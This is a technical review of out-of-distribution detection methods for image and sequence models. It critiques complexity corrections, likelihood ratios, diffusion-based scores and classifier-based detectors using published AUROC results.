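The table gives a worked example for four images. The negative log-likelihoods are averages that Serrà and colleagues measured with PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The compressed sizes are invented, except the one for noise, which no lossless code can compress below 8 bits per value on average.

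| Image | Negative log-likelihood | Compressed size | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph (complex, familiar) | 2.20 | 3.60 (invented) | −1.40 |
| SVHN house number (simple, unfamiliar) | 1.19 | 1.90 (invented) | −0.71 |
| Uniform noise | 8.22 | 8.00 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph (complex, unfamiliar) | 2.27 | 3.60 (invented) | −1.33 |

Likelihood alone ranks the house number as the most normal of the four. S ranks it as more anomalous than either photograph because, although the model encodes it in few bits, its compressed size is also small, so little is subtracted. The CIFAR-100 photograph differs from the CIFAR-10 one by only 0.07, and subtracting compressed size can't widen that gap when they compress equally well.

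The example also shows a problem with using zero as the threshold. The house number has a negative S because the hypothetical compressor does worse than the trained network, even on an image outside the network's training data. Serrà and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as setting the threshold from the distribution of S on training images, and their AUROCs don't depend on a threshold.

A more basic problem is that the subtraction assumes negative log-likelihood and compressed size rise at the same rate. If each extra bit of compressed size went with only 0.7 extra bits of negative log-likelihood, S would fall by 0.3 for each extra bit, and complex images would start to look normal. The score would then do well on outliers simpler than the training data but badly on more complex ones.

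With Glow and FLIF, a modern lossless image format, S raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. It also raised the AUROC where likelihood had been mediocre, from 0.609 to 0.931 on road signs and from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA's faces. These last two gains are the most encouraging because likelihood and file size already disagreed on both datasets, which suggests that training had added something that compressibility doesn't capture.

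On CIFAR-100, S reached only 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. The Glow result is weaker than it looks, because S also reached 0.618 when separating CIFAR-10's test images from its training images, where a sound OOD score should give 0.5. With PixelCNN++ the same comparison gave 0.514, so S rated CIFAR-100 images as barely more anomalous than new CIFAR-10 images.

### Other compressors and held-out images

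The results also depend on the compressor, as Serrà and colleagues' own figures for Glow show.

| Training data | OOD data | S with PNG | S with JPEG2000 | S with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

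Changing the file format takes the same model from chance to near-perfect detection on FashionMNIST against MNIST. The format would matter much less if S had removed the effect of simplicity and left only content.

The paper is inconsistent about which compressor produced some of its numbers. Its comparison of Glow models of different sizes is labelled as using PNG, and the AUROC on SVHN jumps from 0.783 for the middle model to 0.950 for the largest. But the largest model's figures match the FLIF results to three decimals on every dataset, so the jump probably reflects a change of compressor and is weak evidence that a larger model helps.

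Schirrmeister and colleagues reimplemented the score with Glow and PNG. It reached 0.754 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far below 0.950. They also tried pairs on which likelihood already worked, and the correction made detection worse. With SVHN as training data, the AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.744 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.979 to 0.795 on CIFAR-100. These drops would be expected if S over-corrects for complexity, because the outliers here are the more complex images. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in how Glow and PNG encode the features common to all natural images.

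They also object that the original results are not comparable with anyone else's, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution data in their evaluation. The original text describes this procedure, and Serrà and colleagues confirmed it in writing but could not supply their training code or models. A model usually fits its training images better than new images from the same source, so a detector can get credit for recognising images the model was trained on.

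The objection correctly describes the procedure, but it doesn't explain most of the gap on SVHN. Serrà and colleagues got 0.787 with PNG, close to the replication's 0.754, so most of the difference from 0.950 comes from using PNG instead of FLIF. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) used held-out CIFAR-10 images with another Glow model and got 0.882 with PNG and 0.969 with JPEG2000. A high score on SVHN is therefore possible with held-out images.

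The effect on CIFAR-100 is probably larger. The PNG result fell by 0.11, from 0.683 in the original to 0.573 in the replication. In the original Glow experiment with FLIF, the result for CIFAR-10's own test images differed from 0.5 by about the same amount.

Choi and colleagues found further failures with held-out images. With JPEG2000 as the compressor, their Glow model had an AUROC of only 0.381 on CelebA. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood alone detected uniform noise perfectly, but subtracting the PNG size reduced the AUROC to 0.172. Noise has such a large compressed size that subtracting it makes the noise look normal.

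The complexity score therefore depends less on image complexity, but it also depends on how the model's errors differ from the compressor's. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) handles unequal rates by dividing its test statistic by compressed size raised to a fitted power β, and reports substantial gains in detecting whether an image was in the training set. A fitted power would also avoid assuming a fixed rate in OOD detection, but it could still correct only for complexity, which hardly differs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

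### A background model trained on corrupted data

A compressor is a fixed reference that ignores the training data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained the reference instead. They describe an input as a background part x_B, which follows general statistics of the whole population, and a semantic part x_S, which contains patterns specific to the training data. If the two are independent, then

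p(x) = p(x_B) × p(x_S)

and a large background term can swamp the semantic one. Nobody has to separate the two parts by hand. Instead, the method trains two models:

1. Train a model p on the original data.
2. Corrupt the data by replacing a random share μ of the characters or pixel values with other values, which destroys specific patterns but should leave the general statistics recognisable.
3. Train a background model p₀ with the same architecture on the corrupted data.
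4. Compute log p(x) − log p₀(x), and count a low value as anomalous.

The background cancels in the ratio only if both models describe it equally well. For the semantic part, p must also be more sharply concentrated than p₀, so that p assigns familiar patterns a much higher likelihood than p₀ does.

The method came out of a problem in genomics. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier trained on known bacteria will encounter DNA from unknown ones. They trained an autoregressive network on sequences of the four bases A, C, G and T, and its likelihood separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended strongly on GC-content, the percentage of bases that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and tends to be similar within related groups, but it doesn't identify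 a class by itself.

In an invented example, both models give G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T a probability of 0.2 each, so a G or C takes 1.74 bits and an A or T takes 2.32. A familiar sequence of 100 bases, half of them G or C, takes 203 bits under the background model. It takes only 193 under the main model, which gives a higher probability to a characteristic pattern in the sequence. An unfamiliar sequence of 100 bases, 80 of them G or C, takes 185 bits under both models. The likelihood wrongly ranks the unfamiliar sequence as more normal, but the log-ratio is 10 bits for the familiar sequence and 0 for the unfamiliar one.

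On the real sequences, the ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755. This is a moderate result on a fairly demanding test, since the known and unknown classes are all bacteria and their likelihoods overlap heavily. Ren and colleagues also tuned the method on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested it on those discovered later, which resembles the actual task.

Their setup for images was less convincing. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they tuned the settings using greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 as outliers. These copies show the same objects without colour, so this favours settings that detect a change in colour. The ratio then scored 0.912 on SVHN, according to Serrà and colleagues' comparison table.

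What counts as background also depends on the corruption. Choi and colleagues trained several background models for the same VAE, using random replacement, Gaussian blur, and a blur that keeps only the strongest components of a frequency transform.

| OOD data, with CIFAR-10 as training data | Random replacement (μ = 0.2) | Gaussian blur | Frequency blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.050 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
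| MNIST | 0.825 | 0.117 | 0.157 |
| Constant images | 0.223 | 0.713 | 0.928 |
| CelebA | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.373 |

The corruption that works on SVHN fails on MNIST, the one that works on MNIST fails on SVHN, and none of the three works on CelebA. Choi and colleagues chose the settings for random replacement by their results on MNIST, which partly explains the contrast in the MNIST column. The difference in models also matters, since Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++. Still, a background model that isolated the semantic part of an image should not need different corruptions for house numbers and handwritten digits.

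### House numbers at different brightness

In a more controlled test, Choi and colleagues kept the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the brightness of the SVHN images by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. The house numbers in the images stay the same, so an OOD score that depended on content should barely change.

| Score | OOD data | 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | SVHN | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
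| Ratio, frequency blur | SVHN | 0.653 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.886 |
| Ratio, random replacement | SVHN | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | CelebA | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Ratio, random replacement | CelebA | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |

The blur-based ratio detects dark house numbers almost perfectly, but scores most of the bright ones as more normal than CIFAR-10's own photographs. Its drop in detection from dark to bright images is even larger for faces. The ratio based on random replacement shows the opposite trend, so it detects the same faces better when they are brightened.

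Multiplying pixel values also changes contrast, and bright areas probably reach the maximum value and become flat, so the test doesn't separate the effect of brightness from those of contrast and smoothness. But all three are low-level statistics, so the result is direct evidence that these ratios replace one low-level dependence with another. The score of 0.947 at normal brightness didn't show this.

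The frequency-blur ratio is steadier on SVHN except at the darkest setting. Choi and colleagues also propose ROSE, a score that estimates how much the model's parameters would change if the test image were added to the training data. It stayed between 0.807 and 0.965 on SVHN and between 0.774 and 0.976 on CelebA at all nine brightness levels. Stability under brightness changes doesn't guarantee sensitivity to content, though. ROSE with the same VAE scored only 0.526 on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Choi and colleagues did not include the compressed-size score in the brightness test or try any of the scores on CIFAR-100.

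### A reference model of general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced corrupted data with real photographs. They trained a reference Glow on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, continued training a copy of it on CIFAR-10, and compared the two:

score(x) = log p_CIFAR-10(x) − log p_general(x)

A low score counts as anomalous. Features that all photographs share should be equally predictable under both models and so cancel out. This leaves a small difference between two large numbers. On a CIFAR-10 test image, the specialised copy needs only about 150 fewer bits out of more than 10,000.

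The cancellation works only if the two models make similar errors. When Schirrmeister and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 Glow with a PixelCNN++ trained on general images, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.166. PixelCNN++ predicts CIFAR photographs much better than Glow does but has a smaller advantage on SVHN's house numbers, so the comparison made the photographs look anomalous.

They also proposed a score that needs no reference model. It uses only the contribution of Glow's last scale, because the earlier scales carry mostly local features and dominate the total. The last scale works on a 4 × 4 grid with 48 channels. For its output z₃ the score is

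c₃(x) = log q(z₃) + log |det ∂z₃/∂h₂|

where q is the target Gaussian and h₂ is what the second scale passes on. The table compares these scores on held-out images, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| Ratio to PNG | 0.754 | 0.573 | 0.836 |
| Ratio to general-image Glow | 0.939 | 0.668 | 0.892 |
| Last scale only | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |

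The general-image ratio scored best of the four on all three datasets. It also scored 1.000 on the reverse pair, with SVHN as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, where PNG had lowered the score. But it gained only 0.15 over likelihood on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.85 on SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it scored 0.528, close to chance. Most of its success thus comes from removing the bias towards smooth images, and only a small part from detecting new kinds of objects.

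Even that small part may not be entirely semantic, because the ratio responds to anything that makes CIFAR-10 differ from photographs in general, including the colours and backgrounds typical of its ten classes. An experiment on brain scans shows that the ratio can detect changes in appearance even when the subject is the same. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on one type of magnetic resonance image and used three other types, in which the tissue looks different, as OOD. Likelihood scored 0.533, the ratio to the general-image model scored 0.683, and the ratio to a model trained on all four scan types, including the OOD ones, scored 0.783.

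The last-scale score has a similar limitation. It discards the fine detail that favours smooth images, but a 4 × 4 grid can still represent the broad arrangement of light and colour, and a tiny network can separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN using little else. The score's AUROC is 0.929 on SVHN but only 0.600 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that much of its performance on SVHN comes from differences in light and colour.

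Schirrmeister and colleagues improved performance on CIFAR-100 a lot by treating the general images as outliers during training. They penalised the CIFAR-10 model whenever it gave one of these images too high a likelihood compared with the reference model. The ratio then scored 0.986 on SVHN and 0.845 on CIFAR-100, and the last scale scored 0.964 and 0.854.

These are the strongest results here on images with similar statistics, but CIFAR-100 comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same collection as the training outliers, so the model had been trained to reject photographs much like those in the test. It also scored 0.906 on Tiny ImageNet, which has a different source, so the benefit extends somewhat beyond that collection, although shrinking those images to 32 × 32 could have left detectable artifacts. With CIFAR-100 as training data, the ratio reached only 0.598 on CIFAR-10. Training against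 general photographs seems to help much more when the known classes are few and distinct than when they cover a wide range of objects.

### Corrections for diffusion models

Diffusion models share this bias. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 also concentrates on low-level correlations when its loss is used as the OOD score.

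*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* proposes a correction that gets both halves of the ratio from one model. The method adds noise to an image at many levels, measures how well the model predicts the noise at each, and computes

corrected score = average loss at low noise levels − average loss at all noise levels

A low value counts as anomalous. The low-noise loss mostly reflects fine detail, so it serves as the background model. The averages also give more weight to high noise levels, where broad structure matters more.

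| Training data | OOD data | Full loss | Lowest half of noise levels as background | Lowest third | Lowest twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.947 |

The large gain on FashionMNIST against MNIST makes sense, because MNIST has the lower loss only at low noise, and the subtraction brings out that contrast. SVHN has the lower loss at every noise level, so there is less contrast to bring out, and the gain is at most 0.023. The best cutoff between low and high noise also differs between the dataset pairs, and finding it required the test results.

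The paper tests only these two pairs. In both, the OOD images are simpler than the training data, so the results can't show whether the score detects unfamiliar content or just a difference in how loss changes with noise, which is another image statistic. CIFAR-100 would have been easy to add.

The same bias occurs outside image recognition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) trained a diffusion model on molecular structures and held out whole families of proteins. The model's likelihoods ranked the held-out families sensibly on eight of nine datasets, but made the ninth, which contained simple interactions, look in-distribution. Combining the likelihoods with features of the path that each structure follows through the diffusion process fixed this. The paper claims that the combined score is immune to complexity bias, which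 is a strong claim given that only one of the nine datasets clearly showed the bias.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain why a related score, the error with which a diffusion model reconstructs a noisy image, is also unreliable. They prove that, for an ideal denoiser trained on the in-distribution data, the average error on OOD images minus the average error on in-distribution images is

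error gap = denoisability gap + mismatch

The unavoidable error is the uncertainty about the clean image that remains even with the best possible denoiser for each dataset. The denoisability gap is the difference in this error between OOD and in-distribution images, and it is negative when OOD images are easier to denoise. The mismatch is the extra error from using the in-distribution denoiser on OOD images, and it can't be negative. If the unavoidable error is 10 for in-distribution images and 2 for OOD images, the mismatch has to exceed 8 before the OOD images have the larger total error. This split closely parallels that of likelihood into entropy and divergence, and it shows that a better denoiser wouldn't necessarily give OOD images the larger error.

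DUO therefore also measures how strongly the features in one of the denoiser's middle layers respond to small changes in the noisy image. It standardises this sensitivity and the reconstruction error on in-distribution images, then takes a weighted average of the two. Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC on twelve dataset pairs about 6 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier method, and the best results so far on near-OOD pairs.

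DUO's method of choosing the layer improves on tuning with greyscale images. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the training dataset's images from rotated or flipped copies. The copies have exactly the same brightness, colours and contrast as the originals, so a layer can't be chosen for measuring those. But they also show the same objects, and differ only in the direction of edges and the position of light and dark areas. Sensitivity isn't clearly independent of complexity either. At the denoiser's output, it is proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the clean image, and simple outliers are easy to reconstruct because this uncertainty is low. Javid and colleagues argue that middle layers preserve information that the output loses. A brightness test like the one on SVHN would show whether the combined score stays stable when only the appearance changes.

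## Experiments on classifier-based detectors with content and appearance varied separately

Post-hoc detectors use a trained classifier and don't need a density over pixels, so they don't automatically share the bias towards smooth images. But training encourages the classifier to use any cue that separates its classes, including cues unrelated to the objects themselves. A classifier that sorts dogs from trucks may therefore use colour and sharpness, though it could in principle ignore them.

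### How colour and texture reach the scores

A classifier turns an image x into a list of internal features h(x), usually taken from its second-to-last layer. It then computes one raw output per class, the logit z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c, and the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), can be written so that high values count as anomalous:

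S_MSP(x) = 1 − max_c p(c|x)

The Mahalanobis score skips the probabilities and works with the features. It uses the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

S_Maha(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

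Colour and texture affect the maximum softmax probability (MSP) through the logits. Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds, and its waterbird logit minus its landbird logit is 2a + 3b, where a is 1 for a waterbird's shape, −1 for a landbird's and 0 if there is no bird, and b is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. An empty lake has a logit difference of 3 and an MSP of 0.95. A waterbird on land has a difference of −1 and an MSP of 0.73. MSP therefore ranks the empty lake as more in-distribution than the waterbird.

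Low-level image statistics affect the Mahalanobis score through Σ⁻¹, which gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little in the training data. Suppose one feature responds to shape and has variance 1, and another responds to fine texture and has variance 0.01. An unfamiliar shape that moves the first feature by 2 adds 4 to the score, but a noisy sensor that moves the second by 0.5 adds 25. A familiar object photographed with that sensor would therefore get a higher anomaly score than the unfamiliar shape.

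These examples show what can happen, but the cues that dominate in a real classifier depend on what it learned. To identify them, experimenters have to vary content and appearance separately.

### Held-out classes, sketches and matched photographs

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, objected early to treating whole datasets as OOD. They argued that the useful cases are those that differ in meaning, and that the task determines which differences count as meaningful. For example, a lake behind a bird is irrelevant to classifying the bird but central to classifying the scene. One way to test whether a detector finds such differences is to hold out classes from a single dataset, as in open-set recognition.

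In a small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, and used its dogs as OOD data. The classifier reached 95% accuracy on its three classes, but the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537 on dogs because the network, which had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, gave the two almost entirely overlapping features.

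Held-out classes aren't always this hard to detect. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, removed one class at a time from a collection of scanned documents, retrained the model, and got Mahalanobis AUROCs between 0.862 and 0.937 for the four classes tested. Memos and forms may differ in page layout as well as in content, which would make them easier to detect. *Decodable but Not Detectable* also shows how leaving the OOD class in the training data can distort these tests. When memos counted as OOD but stayed in the training data, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.555, and a detector based on perturbing the network reached 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos from training, the two rose to 0.937 and 0.911.

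*Generalized ODIN* (2020) compares the two shifts more directly, using DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six visual styles. It splits the classes into groups A and B and trains a classifier on photographs from group A. Photographs from group B change only the content, sketches from group A change only the style, and sketches from group B change both. For MSP, the Mahalanobis score and two other detectors, images with both changes are generally the easiest to detect, followed by sketches of familiar objects, and photographs of unfamiliar objects are the hardest.

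A purely semantic detector would score about 0.5 on sketches of familiar classes, so the ordering is evidence that appearance matters to these detectors. The easiest condition, where both content and appearance change, is also the one that most resembles a dataset pair. But turning a photograph into a sketch is a drastic change, while the two groups may contain similar classes. The result therefore doesn't show that appearance would still have the larger effect if the two shifts were equally large, and there is no obvious way to make them equal.

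William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky tried to keep appearance constant while changing content. For *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), they selected classes by hand from ImageNet-21K, the large collection from which the standard thousand-class ImageNet-1K comes, and left out those that were ambiguous in meaning or looks. On these images, many modern detectors lost their advantage over older ones, and the researchers concluded that many of these detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

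Later measurements on the same images support the finding that they are hard. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-1K photographs that show objects from several classes. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The cause is that these photographs have several correct labels, not their low-level statistics. When a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and MSP counts that uncertainty as evidence of novelty.

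### Grading ImageNet-21K by content and appearance

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the yes-or-no label with degrees of shift. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They built it in four steps.

1. Write captions that combine ImageNet-21K labels with phrases describing style or image quality.
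2. Learn a rotation of CLIP's text features after which one half of the values follows the object and the other half follows the style.
3. Apply the rotation to image features. For each half, measure how far an ImageNet-21K image lies from its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K.
4. Cut each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 subsets of 11.6 million images.

They also generated 320,000 images in 51 styles, because real photographs rarely vary that much. They ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and fitted lines to each detector's AUROC across levels. The table gives the slopes for six of the detectors, in percentage points of AUROC per level. A good semantic detector should have a large slope for content and a slope near zero for appearance.

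| Detector | Real images, content | Real images, appearance | Generated images, content | Generated images, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.59 | −1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | −1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| KNN (distance to nearby training features) | 6.64 | −2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |
| ASH (drops most of the activations) | 5.56 | −1.73 | 3.52 | 0.75 |
| GradNorm (size of gradients) | 1.27 | −0.56 | 2.85 | −0.72 |
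| RankFeat (removes the dominant feature pattern) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 | −1.03 |

On real images, content affects nearly every detector more than appearance does. MSP gains about 39 points between the lowest and highest content levels. Stranger appearance makes unfamiliar objects slightly harder to detect, which Long and colleagues attribute to the classifier extracting the content less well. On the generated images, many of the appearance slopes turn positive. The Mahalanobis score responds to style at least as strongly as to content, so a papercut picture is apparently strange enough to count as anomalous whatever it depicts.

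The two tests cover different ranges, so this result does not necessarily conflict with *ImageNet-OOD*. Only 1.3% of the real images in IS-OOD are in the top two appearance levels, and nearly four-fifths of those are also in the top content level, so real photographs rarely show a large change in appearance alone. The slopes for content and appearance also have no common unit, because a step in one CLIP distance is not equivalent to a step in the other.

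CLIP's separation of content from style is also imperfect. Long and colleagues used each half of the features to classify ImageNet-1K images into their thousand classes. Accuracy was 67.5% with the content half and 7.3% with the style half. The latter, which they consider very low, is 73 times the chance rate, so the style features still contain some content. Their appearance axis is also broader than the smoothness and compressibility that mislead generative models, since it covers style, image processing and lighting. They suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat, the two detectors least sensitive to content on real images, use low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract.

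### Recent detectors on similar and dissimilar classes

These tests used detectors published up to 2023. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) compared nine detectors, several of them recent, before presenting their own, OCO. Their near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, whose images were checked by hand for ImageNet-1K objects. Their far-OOD sets include Textures and iNaturalist, which has photographs of wild species.

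The table shows AUROCs with features from DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without labels. In the last column, the in-distribution set also includes altered ImageNet images, such as corrupted photographs and artistic renditions.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | Mean of five sets | Mean with altered familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit (largest logit) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
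| FDBD | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| CoRP | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| OODD | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| OCO | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

CoRP's mean is 4 points above that of the largest logit, mostly because of a 16-point gain on Textures. On the near sets, it gains 3 points on NINCO and loses 2 on SSB-hard. With features from an ordinary supervised transformer, it gains 13 points on Textures but loses 8 on SSB-hard and 7 on NINCO. Its mean is then almost the same as that of the largest logit, even though it is worse at detecting unfamiliar objects that resemble the known ones. OODD does best on SSB-hard, but it collects features from the test images as they arrive, which the others cannot do.

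Every detector in the table also loses at least 10 points when altered images of known objects are added (last column), and MaxLogit falls to 0.49 on SSB-hard. Some of this loss is reasonable, because a badly corrupted photograph is hard to recognise. Still, a system that uses one of these scores to find new objects would also flag many known objects in unfamiliar conditions.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruption to in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, since a change of weather would affect both. They used 15 types of corruption, including noise and blur, at the highest strength. Detectors that compare an image with stored training statistics, such as Mahalanobis and KNN, fell to an AUROC of around 0.5 on the ImageNet benchmark. The corruption had moved both groups away from the training features, so distance from those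 features no longer separated them.

The line through the average feature vectors of the familiar and unfamiliar images still separated the two groups well. Finding that line normally requires labels, but Lee and colleagues estimate it from the incoming images, which raised AUROC by at least 9 points over the earlier detectors. Their main tests use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images in every batch, a much higher share of unfamiliar images than most cameras would encounter. The OOD images also still come from other datasets, so the line may partly follow texture differences that survive the corruption.

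### Simplicity bias and the objects in a scene

Dai and colleagues attribute weak near-OOD detection to simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to rely on easily learned local cues and neglect how the parts of a scene fit together. They illustrate this with an image of a dog, which is a known class, and a shark, which is not, in the ocean. An ordinary classifier predicts a dog with 52.9% confidence.

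OCO splits an image's features into six parts, classifies each part, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in training. This lowers the confidence on the dog and shark image to 20.8%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, 67.9% of the far-OOD images had combinations not seen in training, while 54.9% of familiar images had combinations seen in training.

This is at best suggestive evidence about standard detectors. One composite picture can't establish a general cause, and the gap between near and far sets would also appear if similar classes were harder to distinguish. A test of simplicity bias would have to give the classifier an easy cue and a hard one and vary them independently. The co-occurrence score also had a modest effect in the ablations. Training the six parts to reconstruct the original features raised mean AUROC from 0.908 to 0.928, and the score added another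 0.009. Without that training, using the score lowered AUROC by 0.013.

### Backgrounds that stand in for objects

Experiments with spurious cues give clearer evidence. A spurious cue is something that often appears with a class in the training data but isn't part of it, as water does with waterbirds. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven standard detectors with a new method, SPROD, on OOD images that contain such a cue but no known object. All the methods used a ResNet-50, and the table gives their AUROCs.

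| Known classes | Cue | OOD images | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bird types (Waterbirds) | Land or water | Backgrounds without birds | 0.623 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| Hair colours (CelebA) | Gender | Bald men | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| Urban and country cars (UrbanCars) | Background and a nearby object | The cues without a car | 0.385 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
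| 24 animals (Animals MetaCoCo) | Eight kinds of background | Two held-out animals | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Items such as bird feeders or graffiti | The items without the object | 0.831 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |

MSP's 0.385 on UrbanCars means it usually ranks a street or field with no car as more normal than a photograph of a car. As in the invented lake example, the background alone makes the classifier confident, while a familiar car in an unusual place lowers its confidence. The distance-based scores avoid this on UrbanCars but do badly on other benchmarks. Mahalanobis, for example, scores 0.918 on UrbanCars but only 0.584 on the ImageNet cues.

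SPROD stores several average feature vectors per class, including separate ones for training images misclassified in an initial pass. Its average score over the five benchmarks is 0.850, against 0.803 for KNN. High scores on the first and third benchmarks should be read with some caution. Both are synthetic, with a bird or car artificially inserted into every training image, and a distance-based detector may respond to traces of the editing. The held-out animals appear in real photographs with backgrounds much like those of the known animals. On these images the best standard detector reached 0.819, and SPROD's gain was negligible.

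Zohrabi and colleagues also varied how often birds appear with their usual background in the training data. Raising the rate from 50% to 90% generally worsened detection, especially for scores based on the classifier's output. The test images still showed backgrounds without birds, so the decline came from what the classifier had learned. Fine-tuning the whole network on the bird images usually worsened detection too, particularly for feature-based scores. A detector's sensitivity to content therefore depends on its formula, the pairings in the training data, and how far training adapts the features to those pairings.

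Not every background can be identified from low-level statistics. Water and forest differ in colour and texture, but identifying a street scene with a fire hydrant requires some object recognition. These experiments show that classifiers can confuse context with content, which is a broader fault than a bias towards smooth images.

### Can a classifier represent novelty?

Li and colleagues argue that changing the score will not solve the problem. A classifier learns to choose the known class that best fits an image, and its features only need to support that choice. MSP measures how uncertain the choice is, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are, but neither directly measures whether the image came from a different distribution. A network trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates the two.

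They attribute the failures of feature-based scores either to information missing from the features or to information the scores don't use. To measure the first, they train a linear classifier on labelled features from both ImageNet and an OOD dataset, and treat one minus its AUROC as error that no feature-based detector could avoid. To measure the second, they restrict the Mahalanobis score to the few feature directions that work best on that OOD dataset, which raises AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing useful directions requires knowing what the OOD images will look like.

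The usual remedies have the same limitation. Training on examples of outliers improved detection on most semantic benchmarks but not on MNIST, and it lowered accuracy on familiar classes with altered appearance by more than 10 points. Adding an "unknown" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown examples, helped it reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

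The strongest reply is that a score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing, provided that the features are rich enough. A network trained on three classes is unlikely to learn to represent dogs, but one trained on a thousand classes or on images from across the internet has to represent far more. Long and colleagues' results support this, since the scores of most detectors rose steadily with semantic distance. Li and colleagues themselves report that larger models and more pretraining data generally improve detection. With the largest DINOv2 encoder, their linear classifier missed only a little over 5% on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, so the features contained nearly all the information needed to separate two semantically close datasets.

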